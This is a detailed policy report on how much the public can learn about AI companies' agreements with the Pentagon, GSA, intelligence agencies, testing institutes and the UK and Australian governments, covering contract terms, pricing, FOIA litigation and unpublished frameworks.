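| Google | Redacted 2025 prototype papers; named on 1 May | Any lawful government purpose; no veto; help with changing filters | Signed wording, price and model versions |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Redacted 2025 prototype papers; named on 1 May | "Any lawful use" | Any limits, safeguards or model versions |
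| Amazon Web Services | Named on 1 May | Agreement in principle to supply a model or help deploy one under "any lawful use" | Whether other developers' restrictions apply |
| Microsoft | Named on 1 May | – | Which models it supplies and whose terms govern them |
| Oracle | Added to the list on 1 May | – | Whether it supplies models or only hosts them |
| NVIDIA | Named on 1 May | – | Whether the deal covers chips, software or models |
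| Reflection | Named on 1 May | – | The product and why the Pentagon chose the company |

The dashes mean only that the reports discussed here give no terms. The announcement's phrase "lawful operational use" suggests that the Pentagon applied a similar standard to all eight companies, but it doesn't prove that they signed identical clauses. OpenAI's agreement, for example, contains extra wording on surveillance.

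### What senators asked for

Senators tried to obtain the terms from the Pentagon and the companies. Elizabeth Warren wrote to Hegseth on 23 March about the Anthropic dispute. Two days later, Mark Warner and five other senators wrote to companies including OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and xAI. The six senators asked each company nine questions and requested answers by 3 April.

The senators asked which models each company had supplied, on which systems and at what classification level. They also asked whether the contract required a human to supervise autonomous military strikes, and which laws it cited in any protections against bulk surveillance.

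Warner and his fellow senators also asked whether companies had an internal procedure for reporting misuse that their engineers saw, because an engineer with a security clearance may be unable to tell executives who lack one. They wanted to know, too, whether any contract limited what companies could tell Congress. The answers appear in neither OpenAI's published clauses nor the published accounts of the other deals.

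Warren's second letter, dated 6 July, asked the Pentagon for the full contract language with all eight companies, including changes that either side had proposed during negotiations. It also requested several comparisons:

- whether all eight companies had accepted the same terms
- whether the Pentagon had offered any of them narrower language than it offered Anthropic
- whether OpenAI's terms had changed between 28 February and 1 May
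- how xAI's February terms differed from those announced in May

Warren also asked whether the agreements allowed incidental surveillance, one of the main uncertainties in OpenAI's published wording.

According to Warren's July letter, the Pentagon had not supplied the details she requested in March. She asked for answers to her new questions by 20 July, unclassified where possible. If she received a reply, it had apparently not made the Google and xAI contracts public by September, when The Intercept was still waiting for them. A senator's letter is not a subpoena, so neither the Pentagon nor the companies had to comply.

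### Military operations that came to light through the press

The public learned from journalists that Claude had reportedly been used in two military operations. In February 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that the military had used Claude, through Palantir, in the January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, and the public accounts did not establish exactly what Claude had done.

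Later court papers support part of this story. Michael said in a declaration that an unnamed Anthropic executive, speaking to one of the Pentagon's software suppliers, had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Press accounts connected this conversation to the Venezuela raid, but Lin did not name the operation in the order or specify whether the executive was worried about ethics, the law or Claude's ability to do the task.

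The incident became part of the government's case against Anthropic, but both sides agreed that the use was permissible. Michael's memorandum said that Anthropic's terms clearly allowed it, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. Publishing the terms in advance could therefore have shown that Claude might support such a raid, but not that the military had used it in one.

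In March The Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command had used Claude in its bombing of Iran, including for "target identification". Hegseth's order had told Anthropic to keep providing its services for up to six months, so using Claude during that period did not by itself break his ban, although The Intercept describes the use as happening despite it. Finding targets would not necessarily have violated Anthropic's limit on autonomous warfare either, if people decided which ones to attack.

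The US military has acknowledged using "advanced AI tools" in the Iran conflict and said that humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. This statement is too general to confirm Claude's reported role. Anthropic may be unable to confirm it either, because it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts and would have to rely on the military or an intermediary such as Palantir to learn how Claude was used.

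## What is published about the discounted offers to civilian agencies?

GSA publishes the price, length and coverage of each OneGov offer but keeps the detailed terms behind a government login. The public can still learn more about these civilian deals than about most of the Pentagon's. In October 2026, GSA introduced a standard AI clause, 552.239-7001, after taking public comments on two drafts. Civilian agencies list their uses of AI every year, but the entries are hard to match to particular contracts.

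### The offers and what became of them

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI made their first OneGov offers in August and September 2025, at prices from $0.42 to $1. By late November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had switched to discounts on metered use, while Google and xAI still charged less than a dollar. The last column of the table comes from GSA's price list, GSA's *Buy SI*, as updated on 25 November. ("SI" is short for super intelligence, the agency's new name for AI.)

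| Company | First offer | What happened next | Offer in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency for one year | Replaced on 1 October 2026 | 50% off metered use until December 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1 per agency for up to one year | Withdrawn in February 2026, later restored and extended, then replaced | 40% off metered use until January 2029 |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | Extended in September and November 2026 | $0.47 per agency until February 2027 |
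| xAI | $0.42 per agency for 18 months | Still running | $0.42 per agency until March 2027 |

OpenAI's first offer also included 60 days of unlimited use of its advanced models, according to GSA. Google's offer, which GSA announced as "valid through 2026," covered a wider set of products, including its Gemini models, video generation and ready-made AI agents. xAI promised to provide engineers to help agencies set up Grok.

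The new OpenAI agreement, which GSA announced in September 2026, runs for 27 months and has no access fee, minimum order or spending commitment. Agencies pay for each token, a short piece of text that the model reads or writes. State, local and tribal governments can also use the discount, whereas the Google and xAI offers are only for federal agencies. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* that Anthropic moved to the same kind of pricing on 27 October.

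Some of the changes to the offers were easy to miss. Google's offer expired on 15 November, and two days later an update to a GSA website gave it a new end date of 28 February 2027. GSA did not immediately respond to questions about the extension, and Google declined to comment (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) also used GSA's website as its source.

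Anthropic's offer is the only one of the four that the government withdrew. On 27 February 2026, the day President Trump ordered agencies to stop using the company's technology, GSA removed Anthropic from the Multiple Award Schedule and from USAi.gov, GSA's platform for trying out AI models. A senior GSA official announced the end of the OneGov deal for all three branches of government, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026).

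After a federal court temporarily blocked Trump's order on 26 March, GSA (2026) said it was restoring Anthropic to its earlier position. But a May copy of GSA's list of offers, *OneGov IT*, still did not include Claude, either because the offer had not fully returned or because the list was out of date. The offer was available again by September, when Anthropic extended it.

### What GSA keeps for government buyers

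GSA's list directs agencies to a "discount sheet" with the latest details of each agreement and instructions for using it. Only authenticated government users can download the sheet. Everyone else has to rely on press releases, short product listings and resellers' web pages, and these do not always agree.

GSA's 2025 press release gave the price of ChatGPT as $1 per agency, but its May 2026 list gave it as $1 per user. An agency buying access for 50,000 staff would pay $1 at the first price and $50,000 at the second. It is also unclear which xAI models are on offer. GSA's release on xAI named Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast, while the May 2026 list had Grok 4 and Grok 4 Mini.

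The signed documents would settle such questions, but the AI company may not be a party to the main contract. OpenAI's first offer reached agencies through Carahsoft, a large technology reseller. *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025), GAO's decision on a complaint about the offer, identifies the contract as number 47QSWA18D008F and the modification that introduced the $1 price as PS-1153. The contract already included ChatGPT, so GSA and Carahsoft only had to revise the price list. Carahsoft's *xAI Government Procurement Contracts* lists the same contract number for xAI's products.

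An outsider can look up these numbers in eLibrary, the GSA website that normally posts each Schedule contractor's price list and terms. Most Pentagon deals give outsiders less to start from. But the posted documents need not include the signed modification, and Carahsoft's contract covers products from more than 300 companies.

The companies' general usage policies are also public, but GSA's press releases on the offers do not specify which policy applies to agencies or whether a later version would bind them. The terms of an agency's order may therefore differ from a published policy. Washington Technology's *OpenAI to give federal agencies ChatGPT access at $1 per year* reported that OpenAI promised not to train its models on what federal staff type into ChatGPT. The press release announcing the offer does not contain that promise, so a reader would need the contract to know whether an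 agency can enforce it.

### Ask Sage's protests

Ask Sage, a small company that sells generative AI to government, challenged the offers in August 2025. It filed bid protests with GAO, which also hears complaints about federal contract awards. The first two concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Washington Technology's *Ask Sage protests a third OneGov AI agreement* (2025), the company then protested Google's offer on much the same grounds:

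- The products did not meet federal security requirements.
- The prices broke the rules on pricing commercial products.
- GSA had avoided the required competition.
- Agencies could become locked in to one supplier.
- The offers did not fit GSA's own OneGov strategy.

Ask Sage also argued that the deals misled agencies about their real cost, as Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA’s $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025) reported.

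GAO dismissed the OpenAI protest on 18 December 2025 without deciding whether any of this was true. GSA had introduced the price by modifying an existing contract, and GAO generally does not review modifications. It makes an exception when a modification goes beyond the scope of the original contract, but only for a protester that is an actual or prospective bidder for that contract. Ask Sage did not qualify because it sells its products through Carahsoft, which made it a supplier rather than a bidder. GAO dismissed the protest over Claude the same day.

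The result shows that GSA can introduce a government-wide offer by changing a reseller's price list, and that a competing AI company may then be unable to challenge it at GAO, though a rival reseller might have a better chance. It gives little indication of whether the $1 prices were legal. GSA also tells agencies that they must still follow the normal ordering rules, including getting quotes, when they buy through OneGov, which weakens Ask Sage's objection on competition.

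The protest led to a public decision that includes the contract and modification numbers. GSA's press release had not mentioned the reseller, Carahsoft, and Ask Sage learned of its role only by emailing the agency.

### What the low prices hide

A GSA official said in May 2026 that agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI offers, making the tools available to about 3.4 million people, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). At $1 each, 120 orders would bring in about $120, so the companies clearly had other reasons to make the offers. The most obvious is the chance to sell to the same agencies later at a higher price.

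Tillipman, the procurement scholar who analysed OpenAI's Pentagon contract, warned of this in a March 2026 paper. Agencies pay almost nothing at first, but by the time they are charged full price, their staff depend on the product and they have lost much of their bargaining power. An agency could switch from ChatGPT to Gemini with little technical difficulty, but its staff build up projects and habits around one tool and do not want to start again.

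Laura Stanton, acting head of GSA's purchasing arm in the summer of 2026, took the opposite view, arguing that the government has more bargaining power when agencies buy together than when dozens of them buy separately. Both effects could be real, because a single large buyer gets better terms than many small ones but still negotiates badly if it cannot walk away.

The renewals partly support each side. GSA obtained discounts lasting more than two years without having to commit to any spending, but the discounts of 40% and 50% are well below the 70–90% that it advertises for OneGov software in general. The comparison is a little unfair to the AI companies, because each model answer costs money to produce, while an extra copy of ordinary software costs almost nothing.

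Agencies would also have struggled to predict the new prices. Before the offers ended, Carahsoft's pages indicated that Google's customers would have to renew at a price per user and that OpenAI's price would depend on the number of users. OpenAI's new OneGov price depends on tokens instead. An analyst at the research firm Forrester pointed out that a few heavy users can then account for much of the bill. Another research firm, Gartner, said suppliers are not open enough about how they count and bill tokens.

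GSA described the OpenAI agreement as giving agencies "stable, discounted pricing", but it announced the discount as a percentage. Its press release contains no price per token and mentions no limit on changes to OpenAI's list price. If the list price rose by 20%, an agency's price would too.

GSA's savings figures have a similar weakness, because the agency did not publish the prices it used for comparison. In September 2026 it credited the AI agreements with saving about $1.4 billion and giving about 3.5 million federal employees access to AI tools, which comes to about $400 per employee. If GSA compared the offers with list prices, $400 is roughly what this access would cost per employee without them.

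Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, told FedScoop in December 2025 that he expected companies to explain their renewal prices using agencies' actual usage and the cost of supplying it. He described such pricing as "transparent to us", meaning the government. The discounts have been published without the usage data behind them.

### The GSA clause, from draft to final version

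Individual offers expire, but GSA's AI clause is meant to set common terms for the contracts that agencies order from. GSA circulated a first draft in January 2026, according to Holland & Knight (2026), and released another on 6 March. It published a much-revised draft in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 17 June. The notice, GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), invited comments until 3 August.

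The final version took effect on 19 October as a class deviation, which lets an agency change its purchasing rules before formal rulemaking. GSA planned to add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule on 6 November, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Contracting officers can choose whether to add it to existing contracts.

#### Permitted use

The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have licensed the government to use AI systems for "any lawful Government purpose", much like the standard the Pentagon was demanding. It also stated that a system "must not refuse" a request because of the company's "discretionary policies". To comply, a company might have had to switch off a filter that enforced its own usage policy, but it would not have had to retrain its model.

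The June draft narrowed the licence, which the contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed. The narrower licence probably survived into the final version, because *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) lists many differences between the June and October texts, and none concerns the licence.

The exact wording matters because the final clause overrides any conflicting company policy or terms of service. A company's ban on a particular use would apply only if it did not conflict with the clause. GSA has published the clause in full, so anyone can check the wording.

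#### The other main terms

The October column below is based on Will's and Wiley's accounts, so a March term missing from that column may still be in the clause.

| Subject | March 2026 draft | In force from 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model changes | Reasonable efforts to offer a new model for 15 or 30 days before the old one goes; notice within seven days of weaker safeguards or more bias | Notice within seven days of weaker safeguards, more bias or worse performance |
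| Data | The government owns what goes in and what comes out; no training on it | Technical system data and the company's own material fall outside "data outputs"; records that reveal how the government works have their own definition |
| Documentation | On request, including test methods and known biases | On request, including test methods for "unbiased AI principles" |
| Neutrality | A "nonpartisan tool" that does not favour "ideological dogmas" | Reasonable efforts to be accurate and objective |
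| Suspension | Until the company fixes performance problems | At any time |

The notice of model changes offers limited protection. Under the March draft, the company would have had seven days after identifying a change to notify the government, so staff could have used a model with weaker safeguards for a week or more before their agency heard about it. The draft did not require the company to tell the public.

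The March data terms would have let company staff look at government data only when strictly necessary to run the system or respond to an incident, and would have let the government see a log of each access. Such limits protect citizens whose records an agency puts into a chatbot. They also make it harder for a company to notice that an agency is breaking the company's usage policy, unless automated checks catch the problem.

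Companies would have had to provide extensive documentation of how their systems make decisions and of their known limitations, and the government could not have released confidential material "absent specific legal requirements". FOIA is such a requirement, but the promise of confidentiality could itself help a company use Exemption 4, which protects commercial information.

The neutrality terms came from a 2025 executive order that directs agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles". The March draft gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma. The final version drops most of this language. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) quotes several people who were relieved, including Tillipman, who said the changes reflected how unworkable the requirement was.

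The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", which the clause's critics find vague. Corynne McSherry of the digital rights group EFF worried that officials could label content they dislike as ideological and refuse to work with the company. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another advocacy group, thought the shorter wording reduced the room for political pressure but did not eliminate it.

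#### What the public could follow

Both the clause and OpenAI's Pentagon agreement dealt with refusals in early 2026. GSA put its "must not refuse" sentence in a public draft in March, so companies and advocacy groups could object while the draft was still open to change. The Pentagon's disputed wording on "minimal refusal rates" became public only in September, through the FOIA lawsuit.

Readers can also see who influenced the clause. GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with serious objections. Palantir wanted GSA to drop the rule entirely. Nvidia argued that duties should depend on who handles government data, and the final clause applies to subcontractors largely on that basis. The clause's definition of records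 that reveal how the government works is very similar to a test Tillipman proposed at a public meeting in July. By contrast, outsiders have not seen the drafts behind OpenAI's Pentagon clauses.

An agency may sign terms that differ from the published standard clause. The March draft allowed the parties to revise several sections in an individual order, including those on permitted use, data and model changes. An agency could have agreed to a ban on surveillance, or given up a protection, without any change to the public text. The clause also contains no prices or model versions, and it does not govern the Pentagon's other transaction agreements, which GSA does not award.

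It is unclear which version of the clause applies even to the new OpenAI offer. GSA announced in September that the agreement would include its "AI terms and conditions", but it did not issue the final clause until the end of that month. The parties may have used the June draft, or agreed to adopt the final text when it was ready.

### Can an inventory of AI uses be matched to a contract?

An agency's inventory of AI uses is the best public source on what it actually does with a model, since contracts list only what it may do. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025, requires agencies to list their uses at least once a year and post a public version. The inventories leave out the uses that have caused the most controversy, because the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt from the inventory and the memorandum does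 not cover national security systems at any agency.

The inventory of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees the federal workforce, listed Claude as a pilot in 2025, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). GSA began offering Claude for $1 in August 2025. A purchasing guide from Carahsoft states that the $1 deal was available only through Carahsoft's GSA Schedule contract, number 47QSWA18D008F. The OPM entry matches the $1 offer on product and customer, and may match on date.

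That makes the Carahsoft contract a good candidate but does not show that OPM ordered under it. The pilot could have begun before August. OPM could also have accessed Claude through Amazon's cloud, which Nextgov/FCW describes as the main way Anthropic's models spread through the government. Axios does not give a contract number for the entry.

Spending records may not help either. Agencies generally have to report an order to the federal procurement database only if it exceeds the micro-purchase threshold, which was $10,000 in August 2025. A $1 order is far below that threshold, so it may go unreported even if it gives thousands of people access to a model.

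Metered pricing could improve this, because a large agency's orders should now exceed the threshold and appear in the spending data. In many cases, the record would still name Carahsoft or another reseller as the seller. If the inventory entry included the order number, readers could reliably match it to the purchase record and request the terms under FOIA.

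## What is published about deals with intelligence agencies, testing institutes and foreign governments?

The least sensitive of these deals are published most fully. The British and Australian governments have published full memoranda with AI companies, but these are short statements of intent without prices or usage restrictions. US officials have published only summaries of their testing agreements, which give the government access to unreleased models. Most public information about deals with intelligence agencies comes from company announcements that don't name the customers. The White House has briefed several companies on its 2026 framework for reviewing new models but refuses to release it.

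### Sales to intelligence agencies

Claude first became available to US intelligence agencies through other companies' systems. In summer 2024, Amazon's cloud business offered Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet in its marketplace for the intelligence community, according to Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government*. This let agencies buy access, but Anthropic did not name any that had.

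In November, Anthropic and Palantir announced that defence and intelligence agencies could use the Claude 3 and 3.5 models inside Palantir's AI Platform. Palantir ran the platform at Impact Level 6 on Amazon's cloud.

Their press release contains more model-access details than the Pentagon's later announcements. It gives the model families, software platform, hosting service, Impact Level and the month access began, but it names no agency and gives no price, duration or usage restriction. The standard warning to investors at the end mentions Palantir's expectations about "the amount and the terms of the contract", neither of which appears in the release. The companies also wrote that Claude would help officials make decisions "while preserving their decision-making authorities". This phrase may reflect a contract term requiring human control, or it may only be marketing.

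*Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* lists 14 partners, including Palantir, Lockheed Martin and Scale AI, that would build Meta's Llama models into government systems. Scale AI made a version called Defense Llama, which can help plan military operations. Meta let developers download Llama under a public licence, so there may be no separate contract with Meta to disclose for some of these systems.

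#### Claude Gov

Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025. Agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" were already using it, according to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), and only people working in classified environments had access. The company suggested uses from strategic planning to intelligence analysis, but named no agency and gave no price or contract terms.

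According to the announcement, the models are better than ordinary Claude at understanding intelligence documents, cybersecurity data and some foreign languages, and they "refuse less when engaging with classified information". Analysts need a model that will work with secret documents, so this change has an obvious practical purpose. However, Anthropic gave no refusal rates and did not make clear whether the models also refuse less on other subjects. It wrote that Claude Gov had gone through the same safety testing as its other models, but included no results.

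A person familiar with Claude Gov told Nextgov/FCW that it could run in top secret environments (*Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*, 2025). Impact Level 6 only goes up to secret, so Claude Gov must be able to run on networks other than the one in the Palantir announcement. Anthropic told Gizmodo that it had developed Claude Gov specifically for the intelligence community (*Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America*).

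FOIA is less useful for intelligence agencies' agreements than it was for the Pentagon's 2025 agreements. The Intercept could request those by company and agency because the Pentagon had announced them. Someone looking for a Claude Gov agreement would have to guess which agency signed it and whether the agency bought directly or through Amazon or Palantir. The agency could then classify the terms. A 1959 law also lets the NSA withhold information about its activities.

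### Anthropic's exceptions for government customers

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which is public, sets the general rules for using Claude. It covers people who use Anthropic's models directly or through cloud providers and resellers. It forbids much of what armies and intelligence agencies do, such as tracking people's movements or communications without their consent, "battlefield management", and operating software that aims weapons.

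But the same policy lets Anthropic sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that adapt the restrictions to the customer's mission and legal powers. The only condition is that Anthropic itself considers the adapted restrictions and the safeguards adequate. An archived version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* already contained this clause. Readers therefore can't reliably tell from the public policy what a particular agency may do. The public policy would hardly have allowed Claude to support a military raid, yet Anthropic and the Pentagon later agreed that the Pentagon's terms allowed it.

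Anthropic explained the exceptions in its 2024 announcement on government access. They allowed "carefully selected" agencies to use Claude for legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence. Anthropic's examples were combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military action early enough for diplomacy. The company kept its restrictions on disinformation, weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations. At that time the exceptions applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2, a grade on its own scale of how dangerous a model might be.

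In this explanation, Anthropic does not give the wording of the exceptions, name the agencies that received them or say how it chose those agencies. Few readers would object to its examples, but "foreign intelligence analysis" covers a much wider range of work. For instance, an agency analysing foreign communications will often come across Americans' messages, and the announcement does not cover what the agency may do with them.

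The published description also went out of date. Court papers from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed that by January 2026, the special policy for the Pentagon's suppliers permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The cyber operations may be consistent with what Anthropic wrote in 2024, because it could argue that an authorised military operation is not "malicious". Intelligence collection is harder to reconcile with that description, because it goes beyond analysis. The public learned of the looser terms through a lawsuit, though Anthropic may have had good reasons for them. The limit to Safety Level 2 may have changed too. The Claude Gov announcement doesn't mention a safety level.

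For the same reason, comparisons between companies' public policies can mislead. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI restricted only the "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which might leave room for legal monitoring, while Anthropic's policy had fewer exceptions. The policies do differ for ordinary customers, but whether that difference applies to an intelligence agency with its own contract depends on the contract.

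Some terms for agencies that buy through a reseller are public. Anthropic's terms for Carahsoft's customers require an agency to follow the Usage Policy and answer reasonable requests for information about how it uses the service. The clause fixes one set of additional terms as of the date an order starts but gives no date for the Usage Policy, so Anthropic might be able to change the policy during an order.

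Anthropic has told a court that it cannot read the Pentagon's prompts on classified networks, so the duty to answer questions would be especially useful there. The company has not published its terms for customers on those networks.

### Agreements to test models before release

The US AI Safety Institute at NIST announced its memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after release. The institute and the companies would research how to evaluate and reduce risks, and the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

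The announcement did not include the text of either memorandum. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes both as not legally binding, so a company could presumably withhold a model without facing a breach of contract claim. The summary doesn't specify how long before release testing would start, whether testers would get a version without the usual safeguards, or whether a company could stop the institute from publishing a bad result.

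The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. It also said that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships, which MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* identifies as those with Anthropic and OpenAI. The only reason NIST gave was that the new versions reflected instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. Outsiders cannot compare the old and new terms because NIST has published only summaries.

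The 2026 summary is more informative about access:

- CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased.
- Developers often gave it models with "reduced or removed safeguards".
- Testing could take place in classified environments.
- Staff from other agencies could join in, and gave feedback through a group of national security experts called the TRAINS Taskforce.

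Testers have good reason to ask for a model without safeguards, since criminals or foreign governments may find ways around those safeguards. But such a model could also be valuable to an agency that wants to break into computer networks. NIST's summary contains no rule on whether the agencies that help with testing may use the model for their own work or keep access afterwards. A sales contract would normally cover this in its usage restrictions, and the full testing agreements may too.

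Outsiders also lost a way to follow the results. In June 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Ted Budd raised the reported pause with two senior White House officials on 26 June.

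### The unpublished framework of 2026

President Trump signed that executive order, number 14409, on 2 June 2026. Its full text is public as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework with three parts:

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on counts as a "covered frontier model". The test is a classified measure of the model's cyber capabilities, and the director of the NSA sets the threshold.
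2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners that get early access.

The 30 days therefore end with the release to selected partners, and the general public may have to wait longer. The order also requires suitable confidentiality and nondisclosure rules for the models the government receives. It gives the NSA a central role in deciding which models to review, even though OpenAI says its Pentagon agreement does not let the agency use its services.

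Section 3 of the order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. But the government was already influencing releases before it finished the framework. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 at first to a small group of government-approved partners. It called this the first such request to a US company. A company that depends on government contracts may find such a request hard to refuse, so the word "voluntary" in the order is weak evidence of how much choice developers have.

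#### What companies and reporters learned

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft of the framework, according to The Next Web. An official told reporters that the framework was not classified, but that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". People briefed on White House meetings told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the finished version covered closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It excluded open models and did not clearly define "state-of-the-art".

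Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported that officials told a handful of companies on 4 August they would not publish the framework's text, but were also planning a public event to promote it. Some in the industry worried that companies left out of the briefings would not take part because they knew too little about the framework. In September, groups as different as the consumer advocates Public Citizen and the free-market R Street Institute signed the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

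#### The FOIA lawsuit

Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, requested the US AI evaluation framework on 7 August and sued four government bodies on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the group also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on. The government soon released 132 pages, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026), an article by the AI critic Gary Marcus, describes the framework as "very partly" revealed.

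On 15 September the two sides told the court that Protect Democracy had narrowed its request to four kinds of records. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in November that the administration had declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement. The refusal came in a letter from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director.

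An index attached to the letter lists 30 records, 60 pages in all, that the government withheld in full, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

| Withheld records | Pages | FOIA exemptions the government cited |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1 (classified information), 3 (protected by another law), 5 (internal deliberation) |
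| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 emails and other messages to AI companies about trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3, 4 (confidential business information) |

The government's case for withholding the framework seems weaker than its case for withholding the messages. In August an official described the framework as unclassified, but in October the government cited the exemption for classified information. The government may have classified the framework in between, or the official may have been wrong. Exemption 5 suits the draft order, which includes discussion with government lawyers, better than it suits the framework, a finished document that officials had discussed with companies.

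For the messages, the government argued that it had taken the names of trusted partners from confidential customer lists. An AI company's customer list is plainly commercial information. But the decision to approve a customer is the government's own, and a court might order it to release those decisions if they can be separated from the customer list. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these claims.

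Outsiders still learned something from this refusal. The earliest message about trusted partners dates from 25 June, the day Axios reported the request to OpenAI and five weeks before the date on the framework. Officials were therefore approving partners before they had finished the written rules. The government identified only one record as covering its legal authority, the draft executive order. Protect Democracy had also asked for the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse connected with the framework, but the index lists no such record. The government may not have written any terms down, or its search may have missed them.

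### The British and Australian memoranda

The UK government has published its memoranda with AI companies. The first, the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), is available in full. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, signed it on 13 February 2025. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) followed in July, and one with Google DeepMind in December. The Australian Government (2026) published a comparable agreement with Anthropic on 1 April 2026, the day the two sides signed it.

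The British and Australian texts with Anthropic are similar enough to compare directly.

| Subject | UK, February 2025 | Australia, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public services | Explore AI tools that help people find government information and services | Explore ways to support the public service's own AI plan |
| Safety | Continue research with the UK's AI Security Institute on capabilities and security risks | Technical exchanges with Australia's AI Safety Institute |
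| Access to models | No terms | No terms for government; steps towards giving local industry and researchers access to Anthropic's infrastructure |
| Data | Use of Anthropic's Economic Index, its data on how people use AI at work | Use of the same index, with attention to mining, farming, health care and finance |
| Legal force | "Voluntary, not legally binding" | "Not intended to have legal effect" |
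| Later purchases | No effect on procurement decisions | No preferential treatment in procurement |

Both documents consist mostly of plans to "explore" and "collaborate". In one of the firmest promises, Anthropic states in the Australian text that it "will align its Australian operations" with the government's expectations for data centres, but even this is not enforceable under the memorandum.

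The UK already had testing access before the British memorandum of 2025. In 2024, Anthropic gave the UK's institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet to test before its release, and the institute shared its results with the US institute. The memorandum provides only that the research partnership will continue. It doesn't specify which models the institute will receive, when it will receive them or what it may publish.

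The data provisions also give little detail. Anthropic provides information to the government through the Economic Index. For data going the other way, the British text mentions "privacy preservation" as a principle and calls the country's "data assets" a strength that joint scientific work could build on. It does not specify which assets Anthropic might use or whether the company could train models on them.

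The UK selected Anthropic to help build and pilot an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's main website. The assistant gives people tailored advice, starting with finding work and training, so users may tell it about their jobs, health or finances. Anthropic describes the project as building on the memorandum, but the memorandum contains no price, model version or rule for handling users' personal information. The parties would have to set those terms in a separate agreement.

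### Why memoranda are easier to publish

The next table sorts the documents by how much of each an outsider can read. "Summary" means an official or company description of at least some of the terms.

| Group | Full text public | Summary only | Existence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agencies | No agreement; only general policies such as Anthropic's | Arrangement between Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon; Anthropic's exceptions for selected agencies | Agreements behind Claude Gov |
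| Testing before release | Executive Order 14409, but no agreement with a company | The 2024 memoranda; CAISI's 2026 agreements | The seven-page framework, apart from what the press has reported |
| Foreign governments | UK memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind; Australia's with Anthropic | GOV.UK assistant | – |

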